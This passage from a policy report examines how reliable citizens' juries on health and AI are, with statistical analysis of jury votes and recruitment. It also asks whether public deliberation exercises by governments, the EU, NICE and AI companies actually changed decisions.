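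| Ireland, 2024 | 24, representative of the population | Sessions over about four months | How should health care use AI? | Alongside humans, under strong laws |
| Liverpool City Region, 2025 | 59 residents | Four days in person, two short remote sessions | What makes data and AI innovation beneficial and trustworthy? | A charter of principles |
| England, 2025 (pilot) | 22 people | Three workshops | How should researchers use AI with sensitive data? | As a tool that doesn't make decisions |

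Nearly all of these groups accepted AI or data sharing, with conditions. This is a sensible answer, but a sceptic could say that the questions led jurors to it. Jurors asked in what circumstances hospitals should use AI will list circumstances. Most of the organisers also worked in health or research, and few would have welcomed a flat refusal.

The Australian jurors also did not have to weigh their conditions against each other. They could ask for local data, independent research, staff training and public education without saying what patients should give up in return. The 2019 juries reached a narrower verdict, but it is more informative because their members had to sacrifice one good thing to get another.

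The Australian organisers could also have asked jurors what they would give up for a safeguard. Suppose an AI system would find 200 cancers a year that doctors now miss, but checking that it works equally well for all Australians would delay its use by a year. A jury that voted to wait would be accepting 200 missed cancers to protect patients for whom the system might work less well. A health minister would learn much more from a 16 to 12 vote on that question than from a unanimous call for representative data.

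## How reliable a jury's verdict is and how far health evidence carries over

A health minister given a jury's 16 to 12 verdict would want to know whether another 28 people would have voted the same way on the same evidence. Organisers don't often find out. Street, Duszynski and colleagues (2014), in *The use of citizens' juries in health policy decision-making*, reviewed 66 health juries and counted only eight that sat in pairs, with both juries in the same place considering the same question. Another 30 considered one question at several sites, so a difference in verdicts might come from the place rather than the jurors.

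### One question, two juries

The two British juries on access to health records, whose members ended up 33 to 1 in favour of using the records, are a good test of reliability because they were a matched pair. Each had 17 members from Greater Manchester, who followed the same three-day programme and heard the same five witnesses. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for each jury separately. The table shows how many members of each jury would let various people use the records, before and after the three days.

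| Who wants the records, and why | Jury 1 before | Jury 1 after | Jury 2 before | Jury 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| NHS staff studying how doctors prescribe | 15 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| University staff studying how doctors prescribe | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| A private company comparing hospitals' death rates | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
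| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 7 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The juries reached the same majority view on five of the seven requests and opposite views on the other two. The first jury accepted the private company and the second didn't, so a minister who had commissioned only one jury would have reached a different conclusion about what informed citizens accept depending on which one it was.

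The juries disagreed about the private company at the end only because they had disagreed at the start, since each gained five supporters for it. On care homes, the first jury gained six supporters. The second was slightly more favourable at first and finished where it began, with three members changing their minds in each direction. Perhaps somebody in the first jury made a good argument that nobody made in the second. The difference could also be chance, because if the public is evenly split, two random groups of 17 will differ by four or more votes nearly a quarter of the time.

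The second jury's answers were also inconsistent. On the second afternoon, four of its members voted in a private ballot against creating the records at all. At the end of the third day, a questionnaire asked them much the same question and offered five answers. One was a plain "no", which nobody chose. In the first jury, eight people voted on the third day to let the NHS simply publish its plans, without giving patients a choice, but only two gave that answer in the questionnaire.

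Some jurors had changed their minds, and one said so during the discussion. Others may have been reacting to the different format. The figure of 33 out of 34 comes from the questionnaire, but the ballots would have given 30. A difference of three matters little with such a large majority, but it could easily reverse a close vote.

### How much a vote of 25 people can show

Suppose 15 of 25 jurors, or 60%, vote for a rule. If they were a random sample of independent people, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would give

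1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percentage points either way. So if the whole public had sat through the same evidence, its support for the rule might be anywhere from 41% to 79%. A survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of only three points.

Even 19 points is optimistic because jurors aren't independent. They spend days listening to one another, and one persuasive member can move several votes. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview many pupils from the same school, and they adjust for it with a number called the design effect:

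design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation within groups, which measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. If *ρ* is 0, being on the same jury makes no difference, and if it is 1, everyone on a jury votes the same way, so each jury supplies only one independent opinion.

If *ρ* is 0.2, two juries of 18, like those on accuracy and explanation in 2019, have a design effect of 1 + 17 × 0.2 = 4.4. The 36 jurors then carry as much information as about 8 independent people (36 ÷ 4.4), and the margin of error on a 60% vote grows from 16 to 34 percentage points. The 0.2 is only an assumption, and two juries are far too few to estimate the real figure. If *ρ* were 0.05, the 36 jurors would count as about 19.

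Large majorities can still be good evidence after this adjustment. In 2019, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for matching kidneys, which is roughly like 7 of 8 independent people agreeing. If an informed public were evenly split, at least 7 of 8 people drawn from it at random would choose that system only about 4% of the time. The votes on recruitment, where Manchester split three ways and Coventry didn't, are much weaker evidence of what other people would have said.

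Making the jury bigger does surprisingly little. With the same correlation, a single assembly of 100 people counts as about 5 independent people, while four separate juries of 25 count as about 17. (Members of a large assembly may influence one another less, in which case the difference would be smaller.)

### Reasons instead of percentages

Defenders of juries can reply that these calculations treat a jury as a bad opinion poll, when its purpose is to produce reasons. For example, the jurors who spotted selection bias in the kidney data in 2019 made a good point, and it would have been just as good if everyone else had missed it.

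The two Manchester juries give this reply some support. Tully and colleagues found that the juries had very similar reasons for granting or refusing access, even though their votes differed. Both thought public benefit was the main justification for access, and both wanted to know whether an organisation had a good record of protecting data. The reasons were apparently more repeatable than the votes, although much of the juries' material came from the same witnesses and the same facilitator helped both write their reports.

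A minister can judge a reason for herself, whoever thought of it. But she will probably also want to know which side won, and newspapers will report it. Some of the most useful things AISI could get from a jury are numbers, such as how many times more expected deaths from hospital attacks it would take to outweigh the risk of an engineered virus. If one jury says five times as many, AISI can't tell whether the next would say three or twelve.

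AISI could check how reliable a jury's verdict is by putting the same question to three juries. Paying the jurors would cost about £29,000, at £9,600 for each jury of 24, and staff and venues would add a lot to that. AISI could use the middle answer with some confidence if the three were close together, but if they were far apart, it could treat the range as a warning and rely more on the jurors' reasons.

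### Who accepts the invitation

The calculations above also assume that jurors start out as a random sample of the public. In practice, jurors are drawn from people willing to give up several days, and only 1.8% of the households invited to the Australian jury produced an eligible volunteer.

Suppose 20% of the public is enthusiastic about AI, and 4% of enthusiasts answer a letter inviting them to join a jury, compared with 1% of everyone else. Of 10,000 letters, 2,000 reach enthusiasts and bring in 80 volunteers, while the other 8,000 also bring in 80. Half the volunteers are then enthusiasts, and quotas for age, sex and region may not change that.

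Organisers can set a quota for attitudes too, but it corrects only for the attitude they ask about. The two Manchester juries had quotas based on a national survey question about privacy and data sharing, and they matched closely on it. Yet before hearing any evidence, five members of one jury and only one of the other would have let the private company see the records. Frost and colleagues add that some theorists object to choosing people by their opinions, because people form many of their opinions in discussion.

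The health juries that Street and colleagues reviewed used about 20 ways to recruit people, including the electoral roll, random telephone calls, market research companies and word of mouth. Their attempts to be representative had mixed results. One steering group drew up a profile to bring in diverse voices, but the jury consisted mainly of unemployed and disadvantaged people. Relying on volunteers is easier and cheaper, but *Evaluating the use of citizens' juries in food policy* warns that it can produce a group of similar people with similar views.

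Another method is to recruit in person, to reach people who would never answer a letter. *Public understandings of potential policy responses to health inequalities* describes three juries held in Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester in 2016, for which recruiters from Ipsos MORI knocked on doors and approached people in the street. Nine of the 56 jurors who gave their details, or 16%, hadn't voted in the 2015 general election, compared with about a third of the UK electorate. Some people claim to have voted when they haven't, so the real gap may be smaller, but even recruiting in person seems to have produced juries with a disproportionate number of active citizens.

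### Who writes the question and picks the witnesses

The people who write the question have some control over the answer. In the Manchester pair, a project board spent nine months writing it. As a precaution, the organisers tested parts of the design on seven members of the public, appointed an independent panel to check for bias, and asked jurors every day whether anyone had tried to influence them. But the difference between the ballots and the questionnaire shows how much the form of a question can affect the answer, even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone.

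Witnesses may have even more influence. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) cite research in which the information people received changed their opinions more than anything else in the process. They rank five ways of choosing witnesses. They consider it worst to let the body that commissioned the jury recommend them, and only slightly better to use an oversight panel. They prefer letting jurors choose from a list of willing candidates or, best of all, name the people they want to hear.

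Jurors who choose their own witnesses would have to do so when they know least about the subject. They may not know what to ask, and may pick people who already agree with them. A reasonable compromise is for an oversight group to choose the first witnesses and jurors the later ones.

In 2013 and 2014, three Scottish juries on wind farms each heard one neutral witness, two in favour and two against. An equal number of speakers on each side doesn't guarantee equally good arguments or speakers. One juror in the Manchester pair of juries thought the difference in quality between the witnesses' presentations was a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury. Most of the other jurors saw no bias, and the suspicion may have been unfair. But if one side had the better speaker, both juries would have leaned the same way, and comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

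Organisers could test whether a particular speaker decided a jury's verdict by putting the same question to two juries, each with its own witnesses for both sides. If the verdicts matched, there would be much less reason to think that one speaker had decided the result.

### Grading the Australian jury

The Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework, or C-JuRI, is a checklist for judging how well organisers ran a jury. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published criteria for evaluating public deliberation in 2021 but gave little practical advice on applying them. To build C-JuRI, Frost and colleagues linked each criterion to a reason from democratic theory, dropped one criterion that overlapped with the rest, and turned the remaining 14 into 77 specific items.

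Five criteria concern the jury's design, including whether it has a suitable purpose, an unbiased question and representative members. The other nine concern the jury's sessions, such as whether facilitators are neutral, jurors weigh the evidence and everyone gets a chance to speak. Evaluators assess these criteria using questionnaires that jurors fill in, transcripts of their discussions and the organisers' documents.

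The Australian jury on AI in health care was the first test of the checklist, and it met 67 of the 77 items. Of the other ten, it failed three, one didn't apply, and six were questions that the researchers thought of too late to ask the jurors. The jury therefore met 96% of the 70 items on which it could be judged.

The jury did well on learning and respect. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and every juror thought the group respected their opinions. In the transcripts, jurors gave reasons, referred to the evidence and discussed trade-offs. But nearly a third wanted more time, probably because the question was so broad, and three didn't think everyone had an equal chance to speak. The organisers had also involved few policymakers and hadn't paid for childcare.

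The three failures all concerned who had influence over the jury. The organisers didn't publish the names of the expert group that advised on the design, tell jurors who chose the evidence, or publish the conflicts of interest of those who chose it. Several of the six missing questions were about influence too. Nobody asked the jurors whether the question was biased, whether the evidence covered everything important, or whether the facilitators had pushed them towards a conclusion. The 96% is therefore weakest as evidence about influence over the jury, which a sceptic would most want to check.

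Other features of the checklist also make a high score easier to get. Every item counts equally, so lending jurors a computer is worth as much as disclosing a conflict of interest. One or two good quotations from more than 30 hours of recordings can be enough to pass an item about discussion, but they don't show how many jurors were reasoning well. The 86% measures how knowledgeable jurors felt, and people can feel knowledgeable after a misleading talk.

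Three of the four evaluators had also helped to run the jury. They invited the fourth to give an independent view, but that person worked at the same research centre. The evaluators deserve credit for publishing their failures, and they recommend that an outsider observe future juries. Lack of independence is a common problem in such evaluations. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* examined 29 cases and found that researchers who evaluated their own events tended to focus on the positives.

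Most health juries have given outsiders much less to examine. In *CJCheck Stage 1*, Thomas, Sims and colleagues (2016) listed 17 things that a published account of a jury should include and checked 38 studies for them. On average, the studies reported 53% of the items, and none reported all 17.

| What the study reported | Share of the 38 studies |
|---|---|
| Number of jurors | 92% |
| The jury's verdict | 84% |
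| How organisers recruited the jurors | 66% |
| How and why they chose the experts | 45% |
| What materials jurors received | 26% |
| The experts' actual presentations | 5% |

Thomas and colleagues didn't ask the researchers for missing details, so some of these juries were probably better than their published accounts suggest. But readers can't judge whether a clever presentation swayed the jury without seeing the presentation, and only two of the 38 studies made theirs available. Thomas and colleagues think that a repeated jury might or might not reach the same verdict, and that reporting is too poor to tell.

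### From hospitals to advanced AI

Even a perfectly reliable health jury might be a poor guide to how a jury would handle advanced AI. *Influencing health policy through public deliberation* (Degeling, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an open question which health policy questions suit a jury, and AISI's questions are further from the topics health juries consider.

Health jurors have a lot of relevant experience. Nearly all have been patients, and many have waited anxiously for a diagnosis, so they can judge how much a faster or more accurate one would be worth. Some harms from AI may also be familiar, even when the cause isn't. Nobody has lived through an epidemic engineered with an AI system's help, but jurors remember Covid, and in 2017 a cyberattack forced the NHS to cancel thousands of appointments. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to compare with anything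 in a juror's life. On such subjects jurors depend more on their witnesses, so the choice of witnesses matters more.

The facts are also more certain in health. If a hospital tries a diagnostic system on 2,000 patients and it is right 95% of the time, the hospital knows its accuracy to within about one percentage point. Jurors can then argue about whether an explanation is worth some extra errors. No such trial exists for an AI catastrophe, and a jury may hear two well-qualified witnesses give odds that differ a hundredfold. Health juries provide little evidence of how jurors cope with this, since the 2019 organisers told jurors which system was more accurate. Jurors might ignore the odds, choose a figure in between or follow the more confident speaker.

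Health jurors could usually ask for whatever evidence they wanted, while AISI would have to keep some of its evidence secret. It would also have more trouble finding independent witnesses, because many of the people who best understand the leading models work for the companies that make them.

These differences matter much more for some questions than others. Health juries already discuss questions fairly close to whether AISI should test for emotional dependence on chatbots, and the pandemic juries themselves raised the question of who may declare an emergency and who decides that it is over. Deciding how small the chance of an engineered epidemic must be is much further from what health juries discuss. On that question, the health evidence mainly shows that ordinary people will work hard, listen to each other and give reasons for their choices. It doesn't show that their answer would be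 sensible or that a second jury would give the same one.

### A Brussels jury on a system that didn't exist

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury on a topic outside health. Residents of Brussels discussed an imaginary AI system that would decide who got electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough power for everyone.

About 100 people volunteered after a campaign online and in the street, and an algorithm chose 20 of them to match the city's population. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and 9 to the last, although the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends. Some had joined because they were already interested in AI or civic life. With more than half the group gone, those at the last session were unlikely to match the city's population. The Australian jury lost only 2 of its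 30 members over a longer period, so such losses aren't inevitable.

The two expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. People from local energy-sharing groups could have spoken too, but the researchers left them out, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would reach its decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system did not exist. Instead, they wrote stories about good and bad futures and illustrated them with an image generator. In one exercise, they had to choose which of two fictional households should get power. They knew very little about either household, and the discussion became emotional. The researchers concluded from this exercise that some ethical dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

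In the end, the jury produced seven principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs and that it must redistribute power in favour of the disadvantaged. These are decent aims, but an engineer would still not know what to do when there wasn't enough electricity for everyone's primary needs. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that these principles looked much like the abstract ones that experts produce without public involvement.

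The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because the jury was part of a research project on AI. One juror called this the main bias in the process. The limit may have been reasonable for a research project, but it would be a serious flaw in a jury on advanced AI, where the most important question may be whether a company should build a system.

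AISI could avoid part of the Brussels problem by starting with models it has already tested. An evaluator could then tell jurors what a model did, how often, and what the test might have missed. Questions about models two years away would be more like the brownout system, and jurors would need permission to say they didn't know enough to decide.

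## Whether participation changes decisions or is only for show

A citizens' jury could reach a sound verdict on AI and still achieve nothing, because the minister who commissioned it could publish its report and then do what she had already planned. Critics call it tokenism when people are invited to give views that have no real chance of affecting the decision. Tokenism is easier to allege than to prove, because a government that rejects a jury's advice may have good reasons, and one that follows the advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

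### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s Sherry Arnstein advised the US government's housing department on how to involve residents in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. People used the word "participation" for anything from handing residents a leaflet to giving them a veto. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorted these activities into eight rungs by how much power citizens really had.

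| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate and make trade-offs | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Tokenism |
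| 3. Informing | Officials tell people what is happening | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people's attitudes as the problem | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a powerless committee to claim support | Nonparticipation |

Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation. But she called it a sham if officials offered nothing else, because people then have no assurance that anyone will consider their views. She illustrated the point with a French student poster that conjugates "to participate" but replaces "they participate" with "they profit".

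A jury that advised AISI would be on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder at best, so she would have called it tokenism however seriously AISI took it. This seems too harsh, because she was writing about poor residents who wanted power over programmes in their own neighbourhoods and had a strong claim to it. Twenty-four people chosen by lottery have no similar claim to decide how much risk from AI everyone else in Britain should accept.

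The ladder also measures formal power, which can differ greatly from influence. Residents whose council lets them choose the colour of the park benches are on the top rung for that decision, while a jury whose advice leads AISI to test for a new danger is three rungs lower, even though its effect is more important. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. In 2006 the health researchers Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued that its focus on transferring power neglects other reasons to involve patients, such as what they know about their own care.

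### Four checks for tokenism

Four questions do more than the ladder to separate useful advice from advice for show:

- Who set the question? Officials who choose it alone can keep the most important decision out of the discussion.
- Did someone with power promise a reply beforehand? If not, they can wait to see the advice and answer only if they like it.
- Did they give reasons for each rejection? A general letter of thanks can hide the fact that nobody considered the awkward proposals.
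- Can anyone trace a decision to the advice?

The last check, whether the jury changed what the government did, matters most and is the hardest to apply. Suppose the government carries out 12 of a jury's 20 recommendations. If officials had already planned ten of the 12, the jury changed two things at most, even though the government could report a 60% success rate. Better evidence would be the government crediting the jury in an official document, or adopting a policy that nobody in government had suggested before the jury did.

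A cynical government could pass the first three checks without changing any decision, by publishing a reason for rejecting each recommendation. But journalists and MPs could then attack those reasons.

### What ignored advice does to trust

Consulting a mini-public, such as a citizens' jury, and then ignoring its advice may be worse for public support than not consulting one. *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, 2023) reports an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision that politicians made alone, and others about one on which a mini-public had advised. Support for the political system was higher with a mini-public than without one if the government fully adopted its recommendations, but lower if the government didn't adopt them.

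These were reactions to a short description, and people may care less about a real jury that they barely notice in the news. But the result suggests that a minister who commissions a jury risks lowering trust. Suppose following the jury's advice would raise trust by 4 points and ignoring it would lower trust by 6. Commissioning the jury would then raise trust on average only if the minister were more than 60% likely to follow its advice. A minister who already knows that she will reject an unwelcome verdict would do better not to commission a jury.

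Public trust in AI policy is already low. The advisory panel of Public Voices in AI wrote in a Connected by Data article that fewer than one person in four sees their opinions and values reflected in today's decisions about AI. In November 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, warned that participation often lacks effective follow-up, so people can't tell whether their contributions made a difference, according to The Brussels Times' *EU body warns local action key to reviving democracy throughout Europe*.

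### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI, which met in the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit, is the closest Britain has come to a citizens' jury on AI safety. The campaign group Connected by Data organised it. The Sortition Foundation recruited 12 people by lottery, and 11 took part. They attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit, but not the summit itself, and discussed what they heard with professional facilitators.

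The members asked for a global body to govern AI that included citizens, and for a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions. They also wanted support and training for people whose work AI would change. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, they addressed their recommendations to industry, academics and civil society as well as to the government. The advice was therefore relevant to many organisations, but no single one had to respond to it.

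An independent evaluator reported on the panel, which is more scrutiny than most exercises of this size receive. An evaluator can assess whether organisers treated the members fairly, but can't ensure that ministers consider the panel's findings. The government had not commissioned the panel or promised to reply, and it doesn't seem to have published a response.

Officials did have some contact with the panel. *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), a presentation for the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference, lists the panel as an author alongside Connected by Data, the institute and the government department that oversees AISI. The chief scientific adviser made her remark that she knew of no meaningful public consultation on AI at the same conference, so either she hadn't heard of the panel or she didn't think it counted.

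Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, argue that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities must include everyone, and that the panel is helping to bring this about. They lead Connected by Data, so they know the panel well but have an interest in its success. The panel showed that a small group of ordinary people could follow a week of expert argument about AI and produce recommendations, but there is much less evidence that it changed a government decision.

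### What AI companies did with the public's advice

An AI company can act on the public's advice faster than a government, because the company writes the rules for its own chatbot and can change them without a vote in Parliament.

In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published a constitution based on the views of about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

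Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. This was a research experiment, so Anthropic didn't replace its commercial chatbot with the public's version.

The exercise had one effect that outsiders can trace. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and credited the public exercise for it. One principle is a small result from 38,252 votes, but few government consultations on AI have had as much traceable effect.

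Anthropic published a very different constitution in January 2026, a long document that explains its reasoning instead of listing short principles. The company said it had sought feedback from earlier versions of Claude and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. It didn't announce another public vote. It had found the answers from the first one useful, but was free not to hold another.

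In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, but said the experiments were not, for the time being, meant to bind its decisions. One team asked 500 Americans what values should guide a chatbot when, for example, a young Christian woman asks it about having an abortion. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to build on the work. The experiments therefore had a real effect on OpenAI's staffing, but creating the team did not itself change the company's models.

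A later exercise came much closer to passing the checks. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and explained why it had postponed or rejected others. For example, it rejected a proposal to let its models tailor political content to particular groups because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the Model Spec, which makes this one of the easiest cases to trace.

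Meta ran deliberative polls with Stanford University. In the first one on generative AI, in 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human and chatbots that draw on past conversations, provided users know. Meta later held a forum in five other countries, including India and Nigeria, and joined one that Stanford organised for several companies. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of what it changed and what it rejected.

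In August 2025 Reuters used a leaked document to reveal that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and the company removed that part after Reuters asked about it. The reporting had a more visible effect on Meta's chatbots than a weekend of discussion about them by 1,545 people.

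All three companies asked the public how a chatbot should behave once it exists. They didn't ask whether to build a more powerful model, how much danger would justify delaying one, or who should be able to stop its release. Those questions are closest to AISI's work, and an unwelcome public answer to them would hurt a company the most.

### France's promise to use proposals "without filter"

Emmanuel Macron made one of the strongest promises any leader has made to a citizens' assembly. According to the French think tank Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), he committed from the start to sending the most developed proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulations. The convention followed the yellow vest protests, which had started over a fuel tax. It brought together 150 people chosen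 by lottery, lasted nine months and cost €6.7 million. The government asked it for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three: a tax on dividends to pay for the transition, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the constitution's preamble that would place the environment above other liberties. He promised to pass on the other 146 unfiltered. Ministers, industry groups and members then negotiated over them, and many were weakened or dropped.

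Observers disagree widely about how many survived.

| Who counted | Adopted in full | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Democracy Digest | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| European Alternatives, two years after the convention | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* gives the lowest count, which covers the climate bill that the government sent to parliament and measures that ministers took directly. The campaign group European Alternatives found that the government had taken up 18 of the 149 proposals without a filter and ignored only 26. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) could include several more years of laws and regulations in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*. A climate foundation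 commissioned their study and a network that works on climate assemblies published it, so one might expect them to hope for a high figure.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as partial adoption. The convention wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. The government created a lesser offence, which observers could fairly count as either modifying the proposal or rejecting it. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, from a network of environmental groups, lists 12 measures that the network thought belonged in the 2021 budget bill. The bill didn't include them, but the government considered them wholly or partly done. One was to encourage compostable packaging. The government's answer mentioned €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste, which is a related but different measure.

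Even an agreed count would give every proposal equal weight. Suppose 30 of the 149 would have produced half of the cut in emissions. A government could reject those 30, adopt the other 119 and claim an 80% success rate while giving up half the benefit. Averchenkova and colleagues found that ministers had been selective, preferring incentives to regulation. Ministers also responded better to detailed recommendations, which is useful to know when drafting a jury's report.

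The same study contains the best evidence that the convention had some influence of its own. Some of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before its members started work. A government that only wanted support for existing plans wouldn't have needed them.

When the members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it 2.7 out of ten on ecocide, according to Natura Sciences. A source at the environment ministry said that the low marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about disagreeing with some measures. That May, a member of parliament asked the environment minister about the "without filter" promise on behalf of a citizen. She renewed the question the following January, and it lapsed when her term ended in June 2022 (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*).

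Macron could probably have avoided much of this anger by promising less. Berghmans (2024) told a conference that the mandate was ambiguous and that it was arguably right to filter the proposals despite the promise. Members of parliament have a duty to examine a bill, and a president can't promise that they won't change it. If Macron had instead promised a written reason for every change, he could have kept his word while rejecting the same proposals.

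### The European panel that is waiting for an answer

On 22 November 2026, about 150 people, chosen by lottery from all 27 EU countries, finished three months of work on how to make democracy more resilient. They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. AI was one of several topics, which also included online safety and media literacy, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*.

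According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says the recommendations will inform its work and build on the European Democracy Shield, a strategy it had presented a year earlier. It announced no date for a reply. The panel worked on two broad questions. Because the strategy already existed, members could more easily influence how the Commission carries it out than what it contains. An earlier panel, on fairness between generations, had a clearer purpose. FRFG's *Reflections from the European Citizens’ Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* says that panel's 24 proposals were meant from the start to feed into a particular strategy that the Commission had yet to write.

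The Commission has answered other panels, so it would be unfair to call the new one tokenism so soon. According to Mehr Demokratie's *23 recommendations on the EU budget*, the Commission attached the recommendations of a 2025 panel on the EU budget to its formal budget proposal. It told members what it had done with them on 6 February 2026, less than nine months after they had presented their work. A panel on energy efficiency that met in 2024 did not hear back until the same day. If the new panel's members wait between nine months and two years, they will hear back between the summer of 2027 and late 2028. They would probably tolerate a two-year wait for a response to advice on media literacy, but two years is a very long time in AI.

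Missions Publiques' *When Citizens' Recommendations Influence European Policies* reports that all 13 of the energy panel's recommendations received a response and were included in European policies. Missions Publiques helps organise these panels, so it has a reason to present them well, and a 100% success rate is a little suspicious. The panel wanted Europe to reduce its demand for energy before increasing supply, and the EU had already put much the same principle into law in 2023. The panel's members may have strengthened the policy, but they were asking for something the EU already supported.

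The Commission can't promise what the other EU institutions will do. The European Policy Centre's *EU level citizens participation needs wider institutional support* observed that the Parliament and member state governments had shown little interest in the first three panels. It warned that without a prior agreement on how to handle the results, they could ignore the recommendations or pick the ones that suited them.

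### The NICE Citizens Council

The closest precedent for a permanent lay body at AISI is the Citizens Council of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE is an expert agency that decides which treatments are good enough value for the NHS in England to pay for. In 2002 it set up the council, made up of 30 members of the public, to advise it on the moral questions behind those decisions. Members served for up to three years, so that experienced people and newcomers sat together. NICE chose the questions, and the council usually spent two or three days hearing witnesses and discussing each one.

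The council produced well over a dozen reports, and some had effects that outsiders can trace. Its members said that NICE shouldn't favour patients because of their age, but could take age into account where it affected how well a treatment worked or how risky it was. NICE put this principle into *Social Value Judgements*, its guide for expert committees, published in 2005 and revised in 2008. The committees then had to consider the principle when deciding whether to recommend a drug.

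NICE didn't always follow the council's advice. In 2006 most members wanted NICE to allow for a "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even when it costs far more than usual. NICE declined in the 2008 guide, because money spent on that person can't be spent on other, unidentified patients. This rejection wasn't tokenism, because NICE took the argument seriously. It also said publicly why it disagreed, so readers can judge which side was right.

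In 2008 the council considered whether a year of healthy life should count for more if it goes to someone who is severely ill, and nearly all the members thought it should. Fourteen years later, in 2022, NICE introduced a general adjustment for severity, under which health gains for the most severely ill patients count 1.7 times as much as usual. A drug that costs £40,000 for each extra year of healthy life is then treated as if it cost about £23,500 (40,000 ÷ 1.7), which can turn a refusal into an approval. The change can't be credited entirely to the council, because NICE also used other research and had given extra weight to some treatments for dying patients since 2009.

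The last report from NICE's Citizens Council came from a 2015 meeting about the use of anonymised care records. NICE then let the council lapse, and doesn't appear to have published a full explanation. In 2021 it started NICE Listens, which recruits a new group of people for each topic. This may be cheaper and brings in fresh opinions, but no participant stays long enough to see whether NICE remembers what earlier groups said.

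The council's principles could affect what patients received if they entered NICE's guide, because the NHS normally has to pay for a drug that NICE approves in a formal appraisal. A similar body at AISI would lack this advantage, since AISI has no such power over AI models.

### Influence that takes years

Defenders of participation say that a quick search for adopted recommendations misses most of its influence. A minister may reject a proposal that her successor accepts, or an official who watched a jury may write a better policy on something else. NICE's adjustment for severity fits this view, and so does Averchenkova and colleagues' higher count for France, since some of the increase probably came from measures that took time.

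The organisers of smaller panels make similar claims. In an article published by Connected by Data, a convener wrote that two advisory panels, including the one for Public Voices in AI, had led to "tangible improvements in the programmes they were advising". This is plausible because the panels advised research teams that could change a questionnaire the next day. Ministers are harder to influence because they have more people to satisfy.

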